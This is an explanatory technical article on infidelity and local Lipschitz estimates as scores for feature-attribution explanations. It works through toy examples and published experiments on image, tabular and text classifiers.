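# Infidelity and local Lipschitz estimates as measures of explanation quality, from image classifiers to text classifiers

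## Feature attributions and what it means for one to be good

Infidelity and the local Lipschitz estimate are scores for feature attributions, which explain a machine-learning model's output by giving each part of the input a number for how much it mattered. Infidelity measures how badly those numbers predict how the output changes when someone alters the input. The local Lipschitz estimate measures how much the numbers change when the input changes slightly. Researchers introduced the scores in 2018 and 2019 and tried them mainly on images and tables. Others later applied them to text, where a small change is much harder to define.

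A classifier assigns an input x to a class by computing a number for each class, often a probability, and picking the class with the highest number. An attribution explains one of these numbers, called the model score and written f(x). Suppose a classifier gives the film review "The plot drags but the acting is superb" a probability of 0.82 of being positive. An attribution for that score might assign +0.45 to "superb", +0.08 to "acting", −0.21 to "drags" and zero to the other five words. These made-up figures add up to 0.32, the difference between 0.82 and the 0.50 that the classifier gives an empty review.

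For an image, the features are pixels. A 28-by-28 greyscale image of a handwritten digit is a list of 784 brightness values, and an attribution for the score of the class "zero" is another list of 784 numbers. Software usually displays these numbers as a heat map, with red for pixels that raise the score and blue for pixels that lower it. For both images and text, an attribution applies to a single prediction, since the same classifier may rely heavily on the word "superb" in one review and very little in another.

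### Slopes and contributions

Two correct attributions for the same score can contain different numbers. Suppose a model computes f = 2a + b, and the input has a = 0.5 and b = 0.2, so the score is 1.2. The slope attribution is (2, 1), because each extra unit of a raises the score by 2 and each extra unit of b raises it by 1. The contribution attribution is (1, 0.2), because a adds 2 × 0.5 = 1 to the score and b adds 0.2. Contributions are always measured relative to a baseline, which here is an input with both features at zero.

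Slope and contribution can rank the same features in opposite order. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a saver whose capital in ten years will be 1.05 times one investment plus 10 times another. The saver puts $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second. The second investment matters more by slope, because an extra dollar there adds $10 rather than $1.05, but the first matters more by contribution, because it supplies $105,000 of the final $115,000.

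Ancona and colleagues call slopes "local" and contributions "global". *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* (Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues, 2019), which introduced infidelity, keeps those names. They are unfortunate, since most of the field uses "local" for any explanation of a single prediction. Yeh and colleagues also advise comparing slopes only with slopes and contributions only with contributions. In the toy model, for example, the slope of 2 correctly predicts that raising a by 0.1 raises the score by 0.2. Treating the contribution of 1 as a slope would predict a rise of only 0.1, even though 1 correctly measures how much a adds. A test that multiplies attributions by changes in the input, as infidelity does, can therefore give a worse score to a correct contribution attribution.

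### Seven methods

Gradient saliency is the simplest slope method. It takes the derivative of the model score with respect to each feature. For an image, this measures how a tiny change in each pixel affects the score. Saliency maps of photographs tend to look speckled, and Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, suspected that this was because the slopes fluctuate with very small changes to the image. They followed the slopes for one pixel along a path between two images that a person could not tell apart. The slopes changed markedly, although the network classified every image on the path correctly. Their remedy, also called SmoothGrad, adds random noise to many copies of the image, computes a saliency map for each copy and averages the maps. They saw little further change beyond about 50 copies.

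Gradient times input multiplies each slope by the value of the feature, which turns saliency into a contribution method. It is exact for a linear model such as 2a + b, but it can fail for nonlinear models. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a score that equals a single feature x until x reaches 1, and stays at 1 from then on. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so gradient times input assigns x no contribution, even though the score would drop from 1 to 0 if x dropped to 0. The paper proposes integrated gradients, a method that averages the slope along a straight line from the baseline to the input and multiplies that average by the distance the feature has moved. With a baseline of 0, the slope in the example is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the average of 0.5 times a distance of 2 gives a contribution of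 1. The contributions from integrated gradients add up to the difference between the score at the input and the score at the baseline, a property called completeness.

Other methods need no derivatives and only run the model on altered inputs. Occlusion blanks out one feature, or one patch of an image, and records how far the score falls. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which blanks out random sets of words or image patches, runs the model on each altered copy and fits a weighted sum to the results, with copies closer to the original counting for more. The weights in that sum are the attribution.

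*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduces SHAP, which uses a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff. SHAP starts from the model's average output, reveals the features one at a time, measures how much each one shifts the expected score, and averages each feature's shifts over every possible order. For a linear model with independent features, a feature's attribution is the slope times the feature's distance from its average. If a and b both averaged 0.4 in the data, SHAP would give +0.2 to a and −0.2 to b, although b adds 0.2 against a baseline of zero.

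The table applies the seven methods to the two toy models, with zero as the baseline wherever a method needs one.

| Method | Kind | f = 2a + b at (0.5, 0.2) | Score that goes flat at 1, with x = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | slope | (2, 1) | 0 |
| SmoothGrad | slope | (2, 1) | 0 if the noise is small |
| Gradient times input | contribution | (1, 0.2) | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | contribution | (1, 0.2) | 1 |
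| Occlusion | contribution | (1, 0.2) | 1 |
| LIME | contribution | (1, 0.2) | 1 |
| SHAP | contribution | (1, 0.2) | 1 |

### Four meanings of a good explanation

People who call an attribution good may mean that it is faithful (it accurately reflects what the model does), stable (it changes little between similar inputs), plausible (it looks convincing to a person), or useful (it helps someone with a task such as catching the model's mistakes). An attribution can have any one of these properties and lack the others.

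Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn against confusing faithfulness with plausibility. They imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's actual reasoning. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in this case, because the judge has no reason to doubt it.

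Ancona and colleagues compared integrated gradients and occlusion on an image of a handwritten zero. Integrated gradients gave high attributions to the empty middle of the digit, and occlusion did not. A viewer might prefer integrated gradients, since an empty middle is a sensible clue for a zero. Ancona and colleagues blanked out pixels in the order that each method ranked them and measured how the score changed. At first the score changed more under the occlusion ranking, but after about 20 pixels it changed more under the integrated gradients ranking. They concluded that occlusion better describes each pixel taken alone, while integrated gradients better capture pixels acting together, which a viewer could not have learned from looking at the two heat maps.

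An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a fictional system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust predictions that come with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlighting would have nothing to do with how the model reached its output.

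An attribution that is the same for every input is perfectly stable but carries no information about the model. An unstable attribution, however, may accurately describe a model whose sensitivity to its input changes abruptly. The slopes that Smilkov and colleagues plotted fluctuated even though they were the true derivatives at each point. Stability tests depend on what Jacovi and Goldberg call the prediction assumption, that on similar inputs, a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar. They consider the assumption better suited to disproving faithfulness than to proving it, because a disproof needs only suitable counterexamples, while a proof would require checking a very large number of inputs.

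Infidelity measures faithfulness, and the local Lipschitz estimate measures stability. Neither involves people, so it would take experiments with people to find out whether they are related to usefulness.

### Why there is usually no correct answer to compare with

Scores of this kind are needed because most models have no known correct attributions to compare against. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that people can't supply them, since anyone who understood the model that well would not need an explanation. People can mark the words or pixels that ought to matter for the task, but the model may use others. Sundararajan and colleagues mention a photograph of a cabbage butterfly in which integrated gradients picked out part of the leaf under the insect. A test that rewards only pixels inside a box around the butterfly would count this as an error, though the network may have used the leaf. More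 generally, Sundararajan and colleagues found no empirical test that could distinguish errors in the attribution method from errors in the model or side effects of altering the data.

There is also more than one defensible way to divide the credit. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, consider a model that multiplies two features, both equal to 1, so the score is 1. Integrated gradients give each feature one half with a baseline of (0, 0), but give the second feature all the credit with a baseline of (1, 0). Occlusion gives each feature 1, because setting either one to 0 makes the score 0. None of these results is a mistake, and Sarpong and Commey hold that asking which is correct usually makes little sense until someone states the assumptions.

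Such disagreements occur in practice. In *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025) ran four methods on a neural network's prediction of diabetes for one patient. SHAP counted the patient's body mass index as evidence against diabetes, while integrated gradients counted it as evidence for diabetes.

A few models are exceptions because they are simple enough to read directly. *Quantifying Explainability in NLP and Analyzing Algorithms for Performance-Explainability Tradeoff* (Naylor, French and colleagues, 2021) checks LIME and SHAP against the true workings of a logistic regression trained on hospital notes. For the one note it illustrates, SHAP's list of important terms matched the real list almost exactly, while LIME's shared only two terms with it. Rawal and colleagues, however, object to the common practice of using a linear model's coefficients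 as the correct explanation for every input. Their objection is sound for contributions, which vary from input to input, but a linear model's slopes are the same for every input.

The other exception is artificial data. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) builds on a collection of computer-drawn birds, where an experimenter can remove the wings cleanly and record how much the score changes. It extends the idea to black-and-white images, tables and time series, but not to text.

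Everywhere else researchers rely on indirect scores. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues cite a review that counted more than 400 metrics. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) attribute part of this variety to the concept of faithfulness, which doesn't specify what changes to the input to try, what response from the model counts in the explanation's favor or how to combine the results. A score can also be hard to interpret alone. *Evaluate with the Inverse* (2025) points out that two explanations may get the same value even though one is better than most alternatives for its prediction and the other is only average for its own. Earlier work often used no score at all. According to figures that Rawal and colleagues cite, about a third of some 300 papers proposing new explanation methods relied entirely on anecdotal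 evidence.

### How text reaches a model

A review has to be converted into numbers before a model can process it. An older method is TF-IDF, short for term frequency–inverse document frequency. It represents a document as a list with one number for each word in the vocabulary. That number is how many times the word occurs in the document, multiplied by a factor that is larger for words that few documents contain. "Superb" thus gets more weight than "the", and the thousands of words that do not occur get zero. The list does not record word order, so "The acting drags but the plot is superb" has the same list as the original review.

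Modern language models keep the order of the words. They split the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and look up a vector of numbers, called an embedding, for each token. The eight-word review becomes a sequence of at least eight vectors, each typically hundreds of numbers long. Derivative-based methods produce one number for every entry of every vector, and practitioners usually add up the numbers for each token to get a single score. LIME doesn't need this step because it works with the presence or absence of whole words, whatever the classifier uses internally.

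Text has no equivalent of a slightly different pixel, whether it is represented by TF-IDF weights or embeddings. Brightening a pixel by 1%, from 0.500 to 0.505, produces a picture that looks the same to any viewer. The smallest possible change to a word like "superb" is to delete it or swap it for another word, which may be "excellent" or "dreadful". A program can add 1% to a TF-IDF weight or an embedding, and the model will return a score, but the altered numbers generally don't correspond to any sentence. Sundararajan and colleagues met the same difficulty when choosing baselines, since a sequence of all-zero embeddings is not a valid text in the way that a black image is a valid picture. They use the all-zero baseline anyway, on the grounds that training tends to leave unimportant words with small vectors.

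Distance is also hard to define for text. Under TF-IDF, replacing "superb" with another word empties one slot and adds to another. The size of the change depends on the two words' weights, not their meanings, so "excellent" can be as far from "superb" as "dreadful" is. Embeddings reflect usage, so words from similar contexts tend to lie close together, but these can be opposites as well as synonyms. Jacovi and Goldberg accordingly describe robustness measures as difficult to apply to language. Naylor and colleagues could not use a single radius to define "nearby" for all their models, because the simpler ones took TF-IDF lists as input and their language model, BigBird, took embeddings.

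## The local Lipschitz estimate on tables, digits and photographs

Images and numerical tables avoid most of these difficulties, because an experimenter can change a pixel or a column by any small amount and measure how far the input has moved. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, introduced the local Lipschitz estimate mainly on data of this kind. They argued that an explanation at one point should stay roughly the same nearby, especially if people want to use it as a simple stand-in for the model there.

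### The definition and its two estimates

A function is Lipschitz continuous if its output never changes by more than a fixed multiple, L, of the change in its input. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola apply this idea to the attribution method, which they treat as a function φ that takes an input x and returns the attributions φ(x). They consider only inputs near x, since there is no reason to expect very different inputs to have similar explanations. The method is locally Lipschitz at x if there are a distance δ and a number L such that every x′ closer to x than δ satisfies

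‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ ≤ L × ‖x − x′‖

The double bars mean the length of a list of numbers, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. Nobody knows the smallest workable L in advance, so the paper estimates it by searching for the largest ratio within a radius ε of x:

L̂(x) = the maximum of ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖ over all x′ within ε of x

The printed formula has "argmax", which would return the neighbor with the largest ratio, but the paper's charts show the ratios themselves.

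For the toy model f = 2a + b, the slope attribution is (2, 1) at every input, so its local Lipschitz estimate is 0. The contribution attribution is (2a, b). Moving a from 0.5 to 0.55 with b fixed at 0.2 changes it from (1, 0.2) to (1.1, 0.2), a change of 0.1 over a distance of 0.05. No other direction gives a ratio above 2, so its estimate is 2, even though both attributions are correct.

Some data, such as the type of charge in a criminal record, cannot change by small amounts. For such data the paper offers a weaker estimate, which compares x only with other cases in a dataset that lie within ε of it. This estimate is easy to compute because there are few candidates. But it can miss instability between the recorded cases, and it has nothing to compare x with when no other case is close enough.

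### The 2018 experiments

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola tested seven attribution methods: gradient saliency, gradient times input, integrated gradients, occlusion, LIME, SHAP and layerwise relevance propagation, which passes the model score back through a neural network, dividing it among the units of each layer in turn. They set ε to 0.1 and, to make the search easier, let each feature move by up to that amount separately. They searched with Bayesian optimization, which uses the results so far to choose the next neighbor to try. Each search could run the attribution method up to 200 times, or 40 times for LIME and SHAP, which are slower.

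A search like this gives only a lower limit on the true maximum. An image of a handwritten digit can change in 784 directions, and a color photograph of 224 by 224 pixels can change in about 150,000, so 200 trials cover very little of the neighborhood.

The tables came from a public repository at the University of California, Irvine (UCI). For each table, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, and drew 200 test cases (100, according to the caption of the results chart). They ran only LIME and SHAP because the other methods needed access to the model's internals. In a dataset of Boston house prices, the search found pairs of almost identical inputs with considerably different explanations.

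The paper used the weaker estimate for COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants with categorical columns. The model was a logistic regression, and the comparison set was the roughly 600 test cases. The paper illustrates the result with the pair of defendants with the largest ratio.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola also explained a small image network's classifications of handwritten digits from MNIST. Adding random noise to one digit barely changed the probability of its class but changed the explanations considerably, especially those from LIME and occlusion. In searches on 100 digits, small changes affected the explanations from every method, LIME most of all. They attributed LIME's sensitivity to the way it scores whole patches of an image and gives most of them no weight.

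They ran only a few searches on full-size photographs because each one took so long. In their example, a ResNet classified a photograph of a dog as a bull mastiff with probability 0.7308. The search found a version that looked the same to a person and had a probability of 0.7307, but its saliency map was markedly different.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola concluded that most methods in use in 2018 were not robust, and that those that query the model on altered inputs were less stable than those that use gradients. LIME's poor result on digits is more striking because the search for its worst case had only a fifth as many trials. But part of LIME's instability may come from its random sampling rather than from changes in the input. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (Conti, Parafita and Brando, 2026) points out that methods that draw random samples can give different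 attributions each time they run on the same input. If two runs on one image differ by 0.01, that noise alone produces a ratio of about 10 for two images that are 0.001 apart. Fixing the random draws can prevent this, but Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola do not mention doing so.

Conti and colleagues measured the noise separately by running each method 50 times on each of 50 cases from four tables. When they explained a random forest, SHAP gave practically the same numbers every time on two of the tables, and its rankings were generally more reliable than LIME's.

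### Units

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola describe both estimates as unitless, but the ratio generally depends on the units of the input. Suppose a model score equals the square of a length, and the length changes from 1 meter to 1.1 meters. The slope changes from 2 to 2.2, so the ratio is 0.2 / 0.1 = 2. The contribution relative to a length of zero changes from 1 to 1.21, so the ratio is 0.21 / 0.1 = 2.1.

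In centimeters, the distance between the inputs is 10 rather than 0.1. The contributions are amounts of score, so they stay the same and their ratio falls by a factor of 100. The slopes are amounts of score per unit of length, so they become 100 times smaller and their ratio falls by a factor of 10,000.

| Unit | Distance between inputs | Ratio for slopes | Ratio for contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
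| Kilometers | 0.0001 | 2,000,000 | 2,100 |
| Meters | 0.1 | 2 | 2.1 |
| Centimeters | 10 | 0.0002 | 0.021 |

The slopes and the contributions are about equally stable in meters. In centimeters the slopes look about 100 times more stable than the contributions, and in kilometers they look almost 1,000 times less stable, although neither the model nor the explanations have changed.

With images, too, storing brightness on a scale from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1 divides the ratio by 255 for contributions and by 65,025 for slopes. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola advise using the estimate only to compare methods, but the comparison still depends on the scale when one method gives slopes and another gives contributions. Saliency was the only pure slope method in their digit experiment, so its rank against the others depends on the brightness scale, while LIME's rank against occlusion or integrated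 gradients does not.

Tables have a further problem because their columns usually have different units. Converting one column from meters to centimeters makes that column dominate the distance between cases, so a fixed radius includes different neighbors.

### Constant explanations and erratic models

Yeh and colleagues note that constant attributions get a perfect score on every version of the measure, including their own max-sensitivity. Xu-Darme, Benois-Pineau and colleagues (2023), in *On the stability, correctness and plausibility of visual explanation methods*, demonstrated this with two fake explanations for photographs. One was a map with the value 1 everywhere except in the top left corner, and the other was a bright spot in the center. Both had a local Lipschitz estimate of exactly zero on all 50 test photographs, better than any real method.

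The usual reply is that stability is one of several requirements. In *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (2018), Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola list it alongside explicitness and faithfulness, and they train models that produce their own explanations, penalizing violations of faithfulness or stability. A constant map would fail a test of faithfulness. This reply justifies reporting the local Lipschitz estimate with a second score, but not ranking methods by the estimate alone, because a method can improve its rank by responding less to the input.

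The other main objection is that an accurate explanation of an erratic model ought to be erratic. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola raise it themselves, using the example of an image classifier that relies on both the object and background noise, with the noise mattering in different ways for different pictures. They answer that how stable an explanation should be depends on its purpose. Someone debugging the model needs to see the noisy pixels, because they influenced the output. Someone who also wants to learn about the objects needs an explanation that leaves out the noise. This second explanation should be even more stable than the model, but it is somewhat less faithful, because it omits pixels that the model used.

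The objection applies to the paper's own experiments. A random forest's output is flat over small regions and jumps at their boundaries, so two nearly identical houses can get different predictions for reasons an explanation should show. The formula for the estimate doesn't require neighbors to have the same model score.

The score did stay almost the same for the dog, but a saliency map shows slopes, and two points with the same score can have different slopes. Suppose a toy score equals x up to 1 and stays flat afterwards. At x = 0.999 and x = 1.001 the scores are 0.999 and 1, but the slopes are 1 and 0, which gives a ratio of 1 / 0.002 = 500. Moving the two points closer to the bend increases the ratio without limit. Many image networks consist of straight pieces joined at bends like this one, and Yeh and colleagues point out that the ratio for their gradients may have no upper limit.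 Max-sensitivity avoids this by not dividing by the distance. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes other versions that average over the neighborhood instead of taking the worst case.

So both of the dog's saliency maps may have accurately described the network. The experiment showed only that a saliency map of one photograph can be a poor guide to how the network treats an almost identical photograph, which matters to anyone who reads the map as a general account of how the network recognizes mastiffs.

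### Smoother explanations and smoother models

Averaging over a neighborhood, as SmoothGrad does, can reduce instability. In *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021) proved a limit on how unstable the result can be. They compared SmoothGrad with C-LIME, a version of LIME for continuous data that adds Gaussian noise to the input and fits a weighted sum to the model's outputs. With the same noise and unlimited samples, the two methods give identical attributions. Each feature's attribution is its covariance with the model score across the noisy copies, divided by the variance of the noise.

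If the length of the model's gradient is never more than G, and the noise has standard deviation σ, then both methods are Lipschitz with

L = G / (2σ)

For the toy score with a bend at 1, G is 1, so noise of 0.1 gives a limit of 5, whereas the plain slope had no limit. The limit does not depend on the number of features, but it does depend on units. Switching from meters to centimeters divides G by 100 and multiplies σ by 100, so the limit shrinks by a factor of 10,000, the same factor as for slopes.

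The theorem describes an average over infinitely many noisy copies, but a program can use only a limited number, so Agarwal and colleagues also calculated how many copies are enough to come close to that average. In their experiments, both methods needed far fewer copies than the theory required, and SmoothGrad needed fewer than C-LIME.

SmoothGrad can score worse than plain gradients when it uses too few copies. When Xu-Darme and colleagues ran it with only 10 copies, its average local Lipschitz estimate under random noise was 2.99, compared with 0.64 for plain gradients. This is probably because each run drew new noise, which changed the map even when the photograph barely changed.

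The model can also be made smoother. In *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*, Khan, Hill and colleagues (2024) call a model probabilistically Lipschitz if, for most pairs of inputs within a distance r, the score changes by at most L times the distance between them. They define the "astuteness" of an attribution method as the probability that two inputs within r of each other have attributions that differ by at most λ times the distance between them. They prove that a smooth model guarantees a minimum astuteness for SHAP, occlusion and several other methods. In their experiments on simulated and real data, smoother models had more stable explanations.

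The guarantee for SHAP is loose. With Euclidean distance, it sets λ to 2L times the square root of the number of features, which is 56L for a digit of 784 pixels. The probability in the guarantee can also be lower than the model's own, and the two are close only if inputs containing exact zeros are very rare, whereas digits on a black background consist mostly of zeros.

Simpson, Millar and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Lipschitzness and The Stable Rank for Comparing Explanation Models*, prefer astuteness to the local Lipschitz estimate because astuteness always lies between 0 and 1 and describes a whole dataset rather than one input. Astuteness depends on the choice of λ, so they propose a normalized version that does not require choosing one. They also prove guarantees for LIME, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients. For integrated gradients, λ is proportional to the largest distance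 between any two inputs divided by the smallest, so the guarantee is very weak if two inputs nearly coincide. Astuteness does not solve the problem of constant explanations either, since they get a perfect score of 1.

### Measures that take account of the model

Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, changed the measure to compare the change in the explanation with a change in how the model processes the input. They trained a small network to separate two rings of points, then added slight noise to a test point. The network put all the noisy copies in the same class, but its internal values for some of them resembled those for the other class. They argue that explanations should differ here because the model reached the same answer in a different way.

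Their three measures all start from the percentage change in each attribution. Relative input stability divides the size of this change by the size of the percentage change in the input. Relative representation stability divides it by the percentage change in the values inside the network, and relative output stability by the plain change in the raw class scores. As in the original measure, the result is the largest ratio among the neighbors, and lower is better. Neighbors are included only if the model predicts the same class for them as for the original input.

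Percentages remove the dependence on units such as meters or centimeters, but they work badly near zero. An attribution that goes from 0.001 to 0.002 has changed by 100%, even if the difference hardly matters, and the percentage change is undefined for a black pixel with a brightness of zero.

Agarwal and colleagues tested six attribution methods and a random control on three tables about credit, bail and income. They took 100 test cases from each table and made 50 noisy copies of each. No method was completely stable. SmoothGrad did best on the representation and output measures, by an average of 12.7%. A constant explanation would have scored better, because its percentage change is zero whatever the model does.

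Dividing by the change in output does not help with the dog, either. The output hardly changed, so the ratio would be very large, even though the change in the map followed a real change in slope. Local surrogate stability, which Xu-Darme and colleagues proposed, deals with this by using the score and the attributions together. It works as follows:

1. Take an input and a neighbor, and record the model score and the attributions for each.
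2. Treat each set of attributions as slopes, and use it to predict the score at the point halfway between the two inputs.
3. Divide the gap between the two predictions by the distance between the inputs, and report the largest result among the neighbors.

In the toy example with a bend at 1, the input 0.9 has a score of 0.9 and a slope of 1, so the prediction for the point halfway to 1.1 is 1. The input 1.1 has a score of 1 and a slope of 0, so the prediction from that side is also 1. The gap is zero, whereas the original ratio for this pair is 1 / 0.2 = 5. A constant attribution of zero does worse, with a gap of 0.1, because it predicts 0.9 from one side and 1 from the other. The true slopes can still leave a gap for other pairs, such as 0.04 for 0.9 and 1.02.

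Xu-Darme and colleagues compared the two measures on a ResNet classifier. They made 50 altered copies of each of 50 photographs, each copy differing from the original by about as much as turning one pixel from white to black. They used either random noise or adversarial changes chosen to lower the model's score. The table shows the average results for some of the methods. Lower numbers mean more stable explanations.

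| Explanation | Local Lipschitz, random | Local Lipschitz, adversarial | Local surrogate, random | Local surrogate, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 0.64 | 10.51 | 0.00 | 0.39 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.90 | 8.99 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| SmoothGrad, 10 copies | 2.99 | 38.77 | 0.00 | 0.59 |
| Constant map of ones | 0.00 | 0.00 | 3.70 | 3.18 |
| Bright spot in the center | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.61 | 1.42 |

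The fake maps no longer score best, but the new measure does not penalize a map for being constant. For a constant map, the gap depends on the size of the map's values and on how much the model score changes. The map of ones did badly because its values were large. A map of zeros would leave only the change in model score, which is usually small under random noise, so it could do almost as well as the true gradients. The measure also treats every attribution as a slope, so attributions that correctly give contributions are at a disadvantage.

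A later study, *There is More to Attention* (Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari, 2025), suggests that the local surrogate score distinguishes poorly between real methods. It applied both measures to seven explanation methods on a vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. On photographs of Mexican buildings, the methods' average local Lipschitz estimates ranged from 1.76 to 13.5. Their local surrogate scores ranged only from 0.0019 to 0.005, and four of the seven were tied at 0.0019.

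Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, use "stability" in a different sense. They keep only the features that an explanation selects, add a few others at random and count how often the prediction stays the same. In one of their examples, LIME's selected patches were enough for a network to recognize a loggerhead turtle, but adding three more patches changed the prediction to a coral reef. This tests whether the selected features are enough to determine the prediction, so an explanation that selects every feature passes automatically.

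Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, return to comparing explanations of similar inputs. To avoid blaming the attribution method for a weakness of the model, they count two inputs as similar only if the model also gives them nearly the same raw score for the predicted class. Random noise is a poor way to find such inputs. In one example, the model misclassified about half of the altered images when the noise was up to 0.05 per pixel, and 85% when it was up to 0.06. They instead train a separate image generator for each input to produce images that resemble it and get a similar score, and then average the change in the attributions. This excludes neighbors on which the model's output changes sharply, but not those on which only its slopes change, so the two dog photographs could still count as similar.

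## Infidelity on image classifiers

Unlike the local Lipschitz estimate, infidelity checks an attribution against the model's output, by comparing the change in the score that the attribution predicts with the change that occurs.

### The definition

For an attribution φ at an input x,

infidelity = the average of [I · φ − (f(x) − f(x − I))]² over random perturbations I

Here I contains the amount to subtract from each feature. The altered input is x − I, so f(x) − f(x − I) is the actual drop in the score. The predicted drop, I · φ, is the sum of each feature's attribution times the amount subtracted from that feature. Infidelity is the squared difference between the two drops, averaged over many perturbations, so a perfect attribution scores 0.

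The toy model f = 2a + b has a score of 1.2 at (0.5, 0.2). Subtracting 0.1 from a and 0.2 from b lowers the score to 0.8. The slope attribution (2, 1) correctly predicts this drop of 2 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.2 = 0.4, and its predictions are also exact for every other perturbation because the model is linear.

Infidelity extends an earlier test by Ancona and colleagues, who set random groups of features to zero and computed the correlation between the drop in the score and the sum of the group's attributions. Correlation ignores scale, so an attribution that predicts exactly half of every drop passes that test perfectly, even though its infidelity is above zero.

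Infidelity also allows changes other than setting features to zero. Yeh and colleagues suggest several:

| Perturbation | What the altered input looks like |
|---|---|
| Fixed baseline | Every feature has its baseline value, as in an all-black image |
| Noisy baseline | The baseline plus fresh random noise each time |
| Several baselines | A baseline picked at random from a set |
| Feature subset | A random group of features has baseline values and the rest stay the same |
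| Square patch | The pixels in a randomly placed square have baseline values |

The square patches are designed for images, where removing scattered pixels destroys little information because the surrounding pixels show roughly what was there. A large image also has far too many possible subsets of pixels to try.

Unlike the local Lipschitz estimate, infidelity does not depend on the units of the input. Switching from meters to centimeters multiplies the perturbation by 100 and divides the slope by 100, so the predicted drop stays the same. But infidelity depends on the scale of the output. If a model's scores and their attributions both double, infidelity quadruples, so values for different models are not directly comparable.

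### The best attribution for a given perturbation

The prediction I · φ is a weighted sum and infidelity is a squared error, so the attribution with the lowest infidelity is the solution to a least-squares problem, like fitting a line to points on a chart. With Δ for the actual drop, the derivation is short:

1. The quantity to minimize is the average of (I · φ − Δ)².
2. Setting its derivative with respect to each attribution to zero gives one equation per feature j: the average of I_j × (I · φ − Δ) is 0.
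3. Together these equations read Mφ = v, where M is the matrix whose entry in row j and column k is the average of I_j × I_k, and v is the list whose entry j is the average of I_j × Δ.
4. If M has an inverse, the best attribution is φ* = M⁻¹v.

Yeh and colleagues write the same solution in terms of integrated gradients, which predict the drop exactly for each perturbation taken alone because of their completeness property. They liken the averaging over perturbations to SmoothGrad. One of the paper's conference reviewers found this comparison vague and called the solution straightforward. The comparison is exact at least when I is Gaussian noise centered on zero, because φ* is then the same covariance formula that Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues later derived for SmoothGrad.

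The earlier model that multiplies two features, f = ab, shows how much the perturbation matters. At (1, 1), setting a, b or both to zero reduces the score from 1 to 0. The gradient is (1, 1). The Shapley values, which SHAP estimates, are (1/2, 1/2), because adding the second feature raises the score from 0 to 1, and each feature is second in half of the orders. If the three perturbations are equally likely, M has 2/3 on the diagonal and 1/3 elsewhere, both entries of v are 2/3, and the best attribution is (2/3, 2/3).

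| Attribution | Predicted drop, one removed | Predicted drop, both removed | Infidelity: a, b or both | Infidelity: one at a time | Infidelity: always both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient (1, 1) | 1 | 2 | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley (1/2, 1/2) | 1/2 | 1 | 1/6 | 1/4 | 0 |
| (2/3, 2/3) | 2/3 | 4/3 | 1/9 | 1/9 | 1/9 |

Shapley values have lower infidelity than the gradient when the possible perturbations are removing either feature alone or both together, but higher infidelity when only one feature is removed at a time. The gradient correctly predicts the effect of removing each feature alone but not both, while Shapley values correctly predict only the effect of removing both. No attribution has an infidelity of 0 across all three removals, because a weighted sum can't reproduce a product. High infidelity can therefore mean that the model has strong interactions between features, even when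 the attribution is the best one possible.

### Known methods as best answers

Suppose that removing both features is w times as likely as removing a alone, and that removing b alone is as likely as removing a alone. The best attribution then gives each feature

(1 + w) / (1 + 2w)

The least-squares solution is 1, the gradient, when w = 0. It is 2/3 when w = 1 and approaches 1/2, the Shapley value, as w grows. The two standard methods therefore solve the same least-squares problem with different weights w on the joint removal.

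Yeh and colleagues prove similar results for any number of features. If the perturbation changes one feature at a time by a tiny amount, the best attribution approaches the gradient. If it removes one feature at a time, the best attribution, converted to contributions, is occlusion. Shapley values result from removing random subsets, where each subset of s out of d features has a probability proportional to

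(d − 1) / [C(d, s) × s × (d − s)]

and C(d, s) is the number of subsets of that size. This formula divides by zero when s = d, which gives the removal of every feature an infinite weight. No actual probability distribution can do that, so the result has to mean that the attribution must predict the total drop exactly. In the ab example, leaving out the infinite term would leave only the single removals, whose best attribution is (1, 1) rather than the Shapley values.

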